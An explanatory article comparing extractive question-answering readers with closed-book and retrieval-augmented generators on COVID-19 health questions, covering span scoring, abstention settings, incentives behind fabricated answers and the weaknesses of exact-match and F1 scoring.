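# Reliability of AI answers to COVID-19 health questions: extracting from a text versus answering from memory

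## How extractive readers and closed-book generators answer a question

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing (computing with human language) in which a program takes a question in ordinary words and returns an answer instead of a search engine's list of documents. The question-answering programs that people have tried on COVID-19 fall into two main families. An extractive reader receives a text along with the question and marks a stretch of words in that text as the answer. A closed-book generator receives only the question and writes an answer from what training left in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

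In the spring of 2020, people searched the research literature for answers to the question "What is the incubation period of the virus?", meaning how long after infection symptoms begin. Tang, Nogueira and colleagues (2020) cite it as a typical example in *Rapidly Bootstrapping a Question Answering Dataset for COVID-19*. Suppose an extractive reader is given this question and *Symptoms of COVID-19*, a public information page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The page contains the sentence "Symptoms may appear 2-14 days after exposure to the virus", and the reader should return "2-14 days", copied exactly. A closed-book generator is given only the question. It might write: "The incubation period of COVID-19 is usually about five days but can last up to two weeks." This reads better and is roughly right for the early virus, but nobody can trace it to a source document.

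### Marking a span

The standard extractive design of the period was BERT, a language model from Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). In the first stage of training, the software hides 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the hidden tokens well from the words on both sides. The second stage, fine-tuning, is a shorter round of training on the actual task. For question answering, the usual material is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which holds about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the passage.

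At answering time the program joins question and passage into one sequence, with a marker between them. BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on every other token in the sequence, the question included. So the "14" in a passage gets one vector when the question is about incubation and another when it is about quarantine. Fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, S for "start" and E for "end". Multiplying S with the vector T of a token gives that token's start score, and E gives its end score. A span that runs from token i to token j then scores

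S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, where j is not before i,

and the program returns the span with the highest sum. Fine-tuning, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts it in its own account of the method, amounts to raising the probability of the true start and end positions.

Some passages do not contain the answer. Devlin and colleagues handle this by letting the model select a special token placed before the question. The token's start and end scores add up to a "no answer" score. The reader returns its best span only if that span's score exceeds the "no answer" score by more than a margin that the developers tune on practice questions, and otherwise it abstains.

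An invented example shows the arithmetic. The passage reads "symptoms appeared after 2 to 14 days", and the model gives these scores:

| | symptoms | appeared | after | 2 | to | 14 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.6 | 5.1 | −1.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| End score | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.7 | 1.4 | −1.5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The span "2 to 14 days" gets 5.1 for its first token and 4.8 for its last, for a total of 9.9. "2 to 14" gets 9.0, and "14 days" gets 8.0. If the "no answer" score is 6.0, the best span scores 3.9 higher, and the reader returns "2 to 14 days" unless its developers have set the margin at 3.9 or higher. "14 days" would be a badly misleading answer because it gives only the top of the range, but it scores just 1.9 below the right span. The two spans share a last token, so the whole difference comes from the first. The model scores the first and last tokens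 separately and doesn't score the meaning of the whole span.

An extractive reader needs a passage to work from, and in a working service a search step supplies it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Action* (Chen, Leaman and colleagues, 2020), a review of language tools for the pandemic, describes the usual pipeline, in which the system cleans up the question, finds documents or passages that look relevant, and then runs a BERT-type model over them to pick out the answer. Most of the COVID-19 systems in the review trained that model on SQuAD and applied it to coronavirus papers without further training, because the COVID-19 question sets were too small to train on.

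### Writing from memory

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, described the closed-book task and compared it to an exam for which the student must memorize everything beforehand. BERT in its usual form cannot do this task because it answers by marking words in a passage, and here it is given no passage. The researchers instead used T5, another Google model, which generates text.

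T5 also learns by filling gaps. For example, it might be given a sentence about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 with several stretches blanked out, which it has to restore. After enough such sentences, the parameters hold patterns that link the name to the date, but the model has no entry for Roosevelt that an engineer could look up or correct. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer questions without a passage. Models with more parameters hold more information. On one version of TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the share of answers that matched the expected one rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with about 11 billion.

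The model writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has written "The incubation period is". It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, such as 0.40 for "2" and 0.35 for "5", with the rest spread over thousands of others. Roberts and colleagues had the program take the most likely token at each step, so it writes "2". After that, "to" has a probability of 0.80, then "14" has 0.90 and "days" 0.95. The probability of "2 to 14 days" is therefore 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.27. The complete answer "5 days" was more likely, at 0.35 × 0.95, or 0.33, but the program could not reach it because it had already written "2". An extractive reader compares complete spans before it returns one. Many chatbots add some randomness to the choice of each token, so the same question can produce "2 to 14 days" once and "5 days" the next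 time.

The model consults no document in this procedure, and Roberts and colleagues observe that it produces realistic-looking answers even when it is unsure. Oniani and Wang (2020) made an early attempt on COVID-19 in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19*, retraining OpenAI's GPT-2 on coronavirus papers. When they asked it about transmission, incubation and environmental stability, it wrongly named wild birds as the animal hosts and gave no incubation period.

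### Retrieving first, then writing

Retrieval-augmented generation falls between the two designs. The system first finds relevant texts, and a model then writes an answer with those texts as input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Its system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of up to 100 words and stored a vector for each. For each question, it fetched the chunks whose vectors matched best (five or ten of them during training), and BART, a text-generating model, received the question together with a chunk.

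In one version of the system, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its probabilities given each retrieved passage. Suppose the search retrieves two passages on incubation, a public health page with weight 0.7 and a research paper with weight 0.3. The model gives "2 to 14 days" a probability of 0.6 given the page and 0.1 given the paper, for a total of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. If "5 days" gets 0.2 from the page and 0.8 from the paper, its total is 0.38, so the system prefers "2 to 14 days". Many later systems skip the weighting and give the model all the retrieved passages at once.

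A generator that is given retrieved passages can still produce answers that are not in them. Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. Their system still got 11.8% of these right, by piecing together clues or drawing on its parameters, where an extractive reader would score zero. The same freedom also lets the model write things that no passage supports.

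Whether a system has a text to work from is therefore one question, and whether it copies or composes is another. Crossing them gives four cells:

| | Copies its answer | Composes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has a passage to work from | Extractive reader, such as BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD | Retrieval-augmented generation; a chatbot using web search |
| Has no passage | FAQ bot that returns a stored answer | Closed-book generation, such as T5 or GPT-2; a chatbot working from memory |

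Chen and colleagues describe FAQ bots, which hold a list of questions with answers already written by people. The bot finds the listed question most like the user's and, if the match is close enough, returns the answer to that question. It fits best in the lower left cell because it doesn't search a passage for the answer or compose one, although the list could be called a text.

A model's category is not always clear from its name. *Transformer-Based Models for Question Answering on COVID19* (2021) proposed three systems, built on BERT, the related model ALBERT, and T5, which can write an answer with or without a passage to draw on. Other systems combine extraction and generation. Chen and colleagues mention two, CAiRE-COVID and CO-Search, that first extracted snippets from papers and then used a second model to summarize them, so that a user could see copied and composed text side by side.

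Present-day chatbots can also use both methods, though less visibly. The same product can answer from memory or run a web search first, depending on a setting, the type of account or whether the software determines that a search is worthwhile. A study of a chatbot's answers on COVID-19 has to state which of these it tested. If it gives only the product's name, readers can't tell whether a good or bad result came from the web pages the search found or from the model's memory, which may be out of date.

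### Why COVID-19 became a test case

Research on COVID-19 grew faster than anyone could read it. Tang and colleagues report around two dozen new papers a day in February 2020, over 50 by March and over 120 by mid-April. On 16 March, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19), a collection of papers that programs can process. The White House had requested the dataset, and its *Call to Action to the Tech Community on New Machine-Readable COVID-19 Dataset*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked AI experts to build tools that could use it to answer urgent scientific questions. *CORD-19* (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) reports 28,000 papers in the first release and more than 140,000 by June 2020. The last update, in June 2022, brought the total to over a million, according to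 *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* (2024).

Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, ran a challenge on the collection. AIhub's *COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19) now available for researchers* (2020) reported that the challenge opened with ten tasks. One of the opening questions asked what was known about transmission, incubation and environmental stability. More than 500 teams took part in the first round. The medical experts who reviewed the entries found summary tables most useful, so the second round asked for tables, and the one on incubation had to give time ranges. Volunteers with medical training checked the promising entries and compiled them into a running literature review.

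COVID-19 was a hard subject for question answering. Chen and colleagues point out that very little text about the disease existed at first, that its vocabulary was new (the virus was renamed from 2019-nCoV to SARS-CoV-2), and that later papers revised or refuted much of what earlier ones had concluded. CORD-19 also included research on older coronaviruses. In June 2020 only about 40% of its papers dated from that year, so a search for "incubation period" could easily return a figure for SARS or MERS.

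When COVID-19 was new, closed-book generators were at a greater disadvantage than extractive readers. The original T5 dates from 2019, so its training data contained nothing about the disease, whereas a reader fine-tuned on old Wikipedia passages could still mark a span in a paper published that day. Models trained in recent years no longer have this problem because they have been trained on a great deal of writing about the pandemic, though some of it is outdated.

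### Supported, fabricated and false answers

An answer is supported when every claim in it follows from an identified source, but that source may be wrong or may rest on thin evidence. For example, U.S. Pharmacist's *COVID-19 Symptoms and Emergency Warning Signs* gives the incubation period as 2 to 14 days, with a footnote explaining that the range came from MERS, a different coronavirus disease. An extractive reader that returned "2 to 14 days" from that page would give a supported answer but omit the footnote. The range held up, and CDC still uses it.

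An unsupported answer contains at least one claim that does not follow from the source. The source may contradict the claim or not mention it. Fact-checking research distinguishes these cases. For example, FEVER, a test set that Lewis and colleagues used, sorts claims into those that Wikipedia supports, those it refutes and those on which it has too little information. A bare closed-book answer has no source, so it is unsupported by definition, even if it is accurate.

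A fabricated answer contains a claim, figure or reference that the model made up. If a chatbot backs the correct range "2 to 14 days" with a study of 4,112 nurses that never took place, the answer is still fabricated. "Unsupported" is a wider term that also covers uncited answers that aren't made up. For example, a closed-book model may reproduce a true figure that it absorbed from a real paper without citing it.

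An answer is false if it conflicts with the facts, as far as the best evidence establishes them, and the facts about COVID-19 changed. *Overview of COVID-19*, part of the US National Institutes of Health treatment guidelines as they stood in January 2021, gave a median incubation period of 4 to 5 days. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Incubation Period of COVID-19 Caused by Unique SARS-CoV-2 Strains*, pooled 141 articles and found averages of 5.00 days for the Alpha variant, 4.41 for Delta and 3.42 for Omicron. Akhmetzhanov, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consolidating Estimates of the Incubation Period for Omicron Subvariants From the Literature*, found a mean of 3.7 days for Omicron. An extractive reader that marks "4 to 5 days" in the 2021 guidelines copies them accurately, but that range is probably too long for someone with an Omicron infection. Anyone grading the answer first has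 to establish which variant and date the question is about.

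## What each design can and cannot guarantee

An extractive reader guarantees that the words of its answer appear in its source text. It therefore cannot invent studies or figures, and anyone who has the text can check the wording in seconds. But it can still select the wrong words, or leave out words that qualify the right ones. The text may also be wrong, out of date, or missing the answer. A closed-book generator does not guarantee that its words appear in any text, because nothing in its design ties its answers to one.

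### Faithful copies that mislead

A model that extracts answers from a text can copy the text exactly and still give a wrong answer. In an invented example, a source says, "Symptoms appeared after a median of 5 days, and patients left hospital after 12 days." If a user asks how long symptoms take to appear, the model may score "5 days" and "12 days" almost equally because both are durations, and it could return "12 days".

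An extracted span can also leave out a negation. An extractive model asked what prevents infection could return "vitamin D" from the sentence "There is no good evidence that vitamin D prevents infection". A span can leave out a condition too. COVID-QA, a set of 2,019 questions that biomedical experts wrote about CORD-19 papers, includes one on how often mothers pass HIV-1 to their children when nobody intervenes. In the copy on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, the gold answer begins "Without specific interventions" and then gives the rate. A model that returned only the percentage would leave out that it applies to untreated mothers.

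Software settings can make such cuts more likely. Developers can run extractive readers with the program in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.pipelines*, which by default considers only spans of up to 15 tokens. Several gold answers in COVID-QA are full sentences much longer than that, so at that setting the program can return only a fragment of them. Haystack, a toolkit from deepset, can display a window of text around the answer, 150 characters by default. A user would then see "no good evidence that" next to "vitamin D". The window doesn't help if the qualification is in an earlier paragraph or a footnote.

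The source may be the wrong one. The HIV question comes from a 2009 paper that ended up in CORD-19 and then in a question set named after COVID-19. If a search step fetched this paper for a question about pregnant women and "the virus", the reader model would copy a rate for HIV. The model's scores measure how well a span fits the question, not whether the document is about the right disease or whether later research has overturned it.

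### A reader set never to abstain

Devlin and colleagues built a "no answer" score into BERT to stop a reader model from returning a span when the text contains no answer. Developers can override the score, and deepset did so for its COVID-19 reader.

deepset's *roberta-base-squad2 for QA on COVID-19* (2020) is that reader's model card, the technical description that accompanies a released model. deepset started from a version of RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, that had already trained on SQuAD 2.0, an edition of SQuAD with unanswerable questions mixed in. The starting model therefore had practice at abstaining. deepset then trained it further on annotated CORD-19 papers, and the card lists the setting no_ans_boost = -100. According to deepset's documentation, this number changes the "no answer" score, and a negative value makes abstention less likely.

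Suppose the question is about incubation and the passage is about hospital ventilation. The best span scores 1.2 and "no answer" scores 8.5, so the reader model should abstain. The setting subtracts 100 from the "no answer" score, lowering it to −91.5, so the model returns the span, perhaps "12 hours". It would abstain only if "no answer" originally scored more than 100 points above the best span. These scores usually lie within a few tens of points of each other, so the setting effectively turns abstention off.

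The card doesn't explain the choice, but a possible reason is that every question in COVID-QA has an answer, so a reader that abstains when tested on it can only lose points. Training also strongly encourages abstention, because the software cuts long papers into chunks and treats every chunk that lacks the answer as a "no answer" example. Most chunks don't answer any given question, so without a correction the reader would probably abstain far too often.

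A developer who downloads the reader need not keep the setting, but the usual tools still hide abstention by default. Haystack's default boost is 0, yet it omits "no answer" results from its output unless the developer asks for them. The Hugging Face program, which the model card gives as one way to run the reader, accepts "impossible" as an answer only if the developer turns that option on. In the forum thread *Question Answering Prediction without answear*, a user described a reader that got 94.7% of 43,498 unanswerable questions right in evaluation, yet always returned some span when run through this program. Another thread, *How to handle impossible Q&A model question when using the Inference API?*, reports the same default in Hugging Face's hosted service and a way to change it through the model card.

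The program does return a score that can warn of a missing answer. It converts the start scores and end scores separately into probabilities, then multiplies the two for each span. Suppose the special "no answer" token gets 0.98 of the probability both times. The other tokens share the remaining 0.02, so no span can score above 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The program still returns the best span, along with its low score. A service that discarded low-scoring answers would recover some ability to abstain, but one that displayed only the words would not.

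### What a closed-book model retains

In an early test of closed-book generation, Roberts and colleagues gave T5 not only the quiz questions but also Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, without the Wikipedia articles that come with it. The exact-match score on Natural Questions was 25.9 for the Base model (220 million parameters), 28.5 for Large (770 million), 30.4 for the 3-billion version and 32.6 for the 11-billion version. A fifty-fold increase in parameters therefore raised the score by less than seven points. Extra training on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 34.8, while the best system with a search step at the time scored 41.5. The researchers checked 150 rejected answers by hand and found that exact match understates the accuracy of closed-book answers.

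Today's models are far larger and retain far more, so the researchers' scores are more dated than their remarks on the design. They note that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure" and that training does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

Some of those scores may not reflect stored knowledge. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) tested BART, the text generator that Lewis and colleagues had used. BART correctly answered 23% to 30% of the questions in three standard sets. On WebQuestions, one of the three, 604 of its 609 correct answers also appeared among the answers to its training questions. On SQuAD, where training and test questions overlap much less, it answered 1.5% correctly without the passages.

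Wang and colleagues then trained BART on the SQuAD passages themselves. To test its recall, they blanked out the words in those same passages that answered questions, and had the model restore them:

| Passages trained on | Blanks restored correctly |
|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% |
| 160 | 72.6% |
| 547 | 66.3% |
| 1,094 | 34.3% |
| 6,020 | 3.9% |

Even when BART could fill in the blanks in a passage, it often couldn't answer questions about it. With 160 passages, human judges accepted only 6.5% of its answers. Training it to write out the relevant passage before the answer raised this to 20.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions, BART filled in only 10.9% of the blanks correctly, down from 72.6%.

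BART was small even for 2021, and the test was strict because the words after each blank also had to be right, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But they show that a developer who retrains a generator on coronavirus papers, as Oniani and Wang did with GPT-2, cannot assume that the model will answer from those papers.

### Rare facts and the reward for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain fabricated answers more generally. They argue that models cannot reliably learn rare facts from their training text, and that the usual tests then reward them for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

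The argument about rare facts starts from a link between how often a language model writes false statements and how well it can tell them from true ones. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so it can also serve as a classifier that accepts a sentence as valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some correction terms, the rate at which the model writes false statements is at least twice the rate at which this classifier confuses true and false statements.

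Birthdays are their main example, because no pattern connects a name to a date. A model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. The share of facts that occur exactly once gives an estimate of how much is missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For arbitrary facts of this kind they show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

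Here s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. Suppose 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, each with 364 possible wrong dates. The two middle terms add up to about 0.01, so a well-calibrated model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

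This bound is not a concern for the incubation period of the original virus, since thousands of documents give it. But the number of patients in one arm of a small trial may appear only once, and is about as hard to guess as a birthday. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It identifies healthcare as a particular concern because specialist terms are common there and users rely on the model for expertise they lack.

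The bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The same incentive to guess applied to deepset's reader on a question set where every question had an answer.

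Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* gives OpenAI's own figures from one test. A GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. That leaves 22% correct for the GPT-5 model and 24% for o4-mini, so ranking them by accuracy puts o4-mini first even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

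The proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% confident can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

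| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, which could be large for a question about medicines. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user, so they settle for explicit, if somewhat arbitrary, thresholds. They add that a search step does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

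### Objections, and tests of the remedy

Some researchers think fabrication has causes beyond test scores. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues object that such a system is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible if abstaining does not count as an error. But people want more from a chatbot than this program offers, so the practical question is how often they will accept "I don't know" as an answer.

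Another objection is that benchmarks are only one source of the incentive. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Better benchmark scoring would not remove that incentive.

The remedy also assumes that models will act on a stated threshold, but *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found little sign that they do. It tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, on short factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when an added line told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and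 by 5.5 points without it. At 0.75 without the line, all twelve versions scored worse than if they had never answered. A chatbot that often declines health questions may likewise be responding more to the wording of its instructions than to how likely it is to be right.

Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In Moon's case study, the four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that always abstains.

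Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that use one fixed penalty, which amounts to one fixed confidence threshold (0.5 if an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains). The paper's own method trains a model to follow different stated targets, and the paper reports competitive calibration with general abilities largely intact. Moon's attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model was more fragile. After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as intended (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75), but it answered 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

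A threshold can instead be applied outside the model. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, converted that judgment into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld answers below the threshold. The filter let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the result depended on which set was used for fitting. In one case, the filter at 0.75 did worse than never answering. A filter tuned on general trivia could likewise fail on COVID-19 questions.

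### When the right answer changes

Confidence thresholds offer little protection against outdated answers. Suppose a health agency shortens its isolation period from ten days to five, and the training text has nine pages with the old figure for every page with the new one. A model that fits this text well gives "ten" a probability of about 0.9, well above a threshold of 0.75. The bound on rare facts assumes training text without errors, so errors from outdated pages are additional to those it covers. Retraining on newer text helps, but the old pages usually remain in the training data.

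The parameters stay fixed between rounds of training, even when the guidance changes. In one example from Roberts and colleagues, T5 named James Brokenshire as secretary of state for Northern Ireland, but the gold answer was his successor, Karen Bradley. By 2020 Bradley had also left the post, so the test set was out of date too.

An extractive reader can extract answers from pages written after it was trained, but only if someone has added those pages to its collection. Without updates, the collection becomes outdated, as a model's memory does. A service that still relied on CORD-19 alone would cite each finding accurately but return nothing later than June 2022.

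Adding new documents leaves the old ones in place, and the search step may rank a superseded page above its replacement because the old wording matches the question better. Somebody has to remove superseded pages or mark them, including official guidance, which agencies revise. Retrieval-augmented generation needs the same upkeep, and its model can still give an outdated figure from memory when the retrieved page is current.

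Still, an editor can replace a page in minutes without retraining the model. A user who follows the citation can often see when the page was written, while a closed-book answer has no date.

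## How exact match scores an answer and what it misses

A question-answering benchmark pairs each question with one or more gold answers, which human annotators marked as correct. A short program compares the system's answers with the gold ones, usually by exact match (EM) and F1. Both measures go back to *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the SQuAD dataset, and both compare the words in the answers without measuring whether their meanings match.

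### From answer to score

The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, first normalizes both answers by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalized answers are identical and 0 if they are not.

F1 gives partial credit. The script splits each normalized answer into words, counts the words they share in any order, and calculates

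precision = shared words / words in the system's answer

recall = shared words / words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answers share no words, F1 is 0. If a question has several gold answers, the script keeps the best score. It then averages the scores over all questions and multiplies by 100. A question the model leaves unanswered scores 0 on both measures, so abstaining scores no higher than a wrong guess, as in the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

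Normalization causes some errors because it removes punctuation, including hyphens and decimal points. CDC's "2-14 days" becomes "214 days". If the gold answer is "2 to 14 days", a reader that copies CDC's wording gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.33, since only "days" matches. The misleading answer "14 days" gets an F1 of 0.67. Normalization also turns "5.1 days" into "51 days", so a tenfold error would count as an exact match.

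### Low scores for right answers, high scores for wrong ones

Tang and colleagues built CovidQA, a test set of 124 question-article pairs, from the literature review produced by the Kaggle challenge. One question asks what proportion of patients are asymptomatic, and a gold answer is "49 (14.89%) were asymptomatic". After normalization, this becomes four words: "49", "1489", "were" and "asymptomatic".

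If a system answers "14.89%", its one word is among the four in the gold answer, so precision is 1, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.40. EM is 0, although the answer is right and more to the point than the gold one. If a system answers "94 (14.89%) were asymptomatic", with a count of 94 instead of 49, three of the four words match. F1 rises to 0.75, although the count is nearly twice the true one.

An answer that drops a negation can score even higher. For example, if the gold answer is "no evidence of benefit" and the system returns "evidence of benefit", all three returned words match, so precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86.

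| Gold answer | System's answer | EM | F1 | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 (14.89%) were asymptomatic | 14.89% | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 49 (14.89%) were asymptomatic | 94 (14.89%) were asymptomatic | 0 | 0.75 | No, the count is wrong |
| no evidence of benefit | evidence of benefit | 0 | 0.86 | No, the meaning is reversed |

The answer that could do the most harm gets the highest F1, because the formula gives "no" the same weight as "were". The score is therefore not a reliable measure of how safe an answer is. An extractive reader can lose the "no" by starting its span one word late.

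Tang and colleagues concede that "14.89%" is arguably the better span. They avoid the problem by scoring whole sentences, so a model is right if it picks the sentence that contains the gold answer. This suits a system that highlights passages for a reader, but it can't be used to grade a generator, which writes its own sentences. The gold answers can be awkward too. For the same question about a different paper, the gold answer is "54 asymptomatic infected cases", a count rather than a proportion, because the paper gives the total number of patients elsewhere. A generator that divided 54 by that total and answered with a percentage would score 0 on both measures.

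People also lose points under these rules. *SQuAD* scored one annotator's answers against the other annotators' answers, as it would a system's. Those answers got 77.0% on EM and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were differences in inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

The penalty is much heavier for a system that answers in sentences. If the gold answer is "2-14 days", the closed-book answer "The incubation period of COVID-19 is usually about five days but can last up to two weeks" gets an F1 of 0.11, because it has 16 words after normalization and shares only "days" with the gold answer. An extractive reader that copied "2-14 days" would get 1. Comparing the two designs by these scores therefore favors the extractive reader even when both answers are correct.

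### Checking the rejected answers by hand

Roberts and colleagues suspected this was happening to T5, and inspected 150 of its answers to Natural Questions that automatic scoring had marked wrong.

| What they found | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 93 | 62.0% |
| Right, but phrased differently | 20 | 13.3% |
| Right, but missing from the gold answers | 20 | 13.3% |
| Question unanswerable without more context | 17 | 11.3% |

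One differently phrased answer was the actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew, where the gold answer was "Kate Mulgrew". When asked where the US launches space shuttles from, T5 named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the only gold answer was "Florida". One unanswerable question was about the latest version of a Microsoft product, which depends on when somebody asks.

Their largest model with extra training on names and dates had scored 36.2 on this version of the test, which allows several answers to a question. Removing the unanswerable questions and crediting the right answers that had been marked wrong raised the score to 57.8. A rough calculation shows where the increase comes from. Exact match had marked about 64 of every 100 answers wrong. If the sample is typical, about 17 of those answers were right and another 7 were to unanswerable questions, which leaves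 about 53 right answers to 93 questions, or 57%.

The correction could only raise the score, because nobody checked the answers the program had accepted. Roberts and colleagues expect the same faults to affect systems that look up their answers, but to a lesser degree. Some of the seven-point gap on Natural Questions between T5 and the best system with a search step may therefore be due to the scoring, but we can't tell how much without checking both systems' answers by hand.

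*ClinicalBench* (2026), a more recent medical test that asks questions about hospital records, checked for errors in both directions. Physicians reviewed 240 verdicts from a program that looks for keywords. They agreed with 54.2%, and found 40.4% too strict and 5.4% too lenient. Most of the errors came from mistakes in the reference answers, but even when the reference answer was correct, agreement was only 64.2%.

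### A COVID-19 system that people preferred and F1 did not

In *Automatic Evaluation vs. User Preference in Neural Textual Question Answering*, Otegi, Campos and colleagues (2020) found that automatic scores and human preferences can contradict each other. Their system had won one of the tasks in the first round of the Kaggle challenge, where experts judged the entries. It retrieved 20 paragraphs for each question and extracted answers from them using SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers. The team fine-tuned SciBERT on SQuAD 2.0 and then on QuAC, a set of conversational questions that often need longer answers. They added QuAC because the resulting answers looked better to them.

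When the COVID-QA question set came out after the challenge, they could test that choice:

| Reader | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SciBERT fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 | 28.72 | 51.01 |
| SciBERT fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, then QuAC | 7.52 | 40.87 |

Adding QuAC made these scores worse. For each of 50 items, the team showed two annotators the gold answer and the top answer from each reader, and asked which reader's answer was more suitable. The annotators could choose neither if both answers were equally right or equally wrong. On average, they preferred the reader with QuAC 18.5 times and the other reader once, and called the rest ties. They agreed with each other 86% of the time.

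Otegi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to answer length. The gold answers in COVID-QA are mostly short, and the reader trained only on SQuAD produced answers of similar length. The annotators tended to choose longer, self-explanatory answers, and the researchers suggest that people find a bare fact hard to check and therefore hard to trust. F1 counts the extra words as errors. If a four-word gold answer sits inside a 20-word span, precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33.

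The test was small, and the team that ran it in-house had an interest in the result. It also measured preference, and people can prefer a longer answer that is no more accurate. But 18.5 to 1 is a wide margin, and the annotators could see the gold answer. At the least, they did not judge the answers to be worse despite a 21-point drop in EM.

### The other "exact match"

Studies of chatbots often use "exact match" to mean something else. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026) defines exact-match accuracy as choosing the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The models tested averaged 85.3% on COVID-19 vaccines. That figure isn't comparable to SciBERT's exact-match score of 28.72 on COVID-QA. Guessing among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time, while a random span from a research paper will almost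 never match the gold answer. Multiple-choice answers also can't lose points for their wording.

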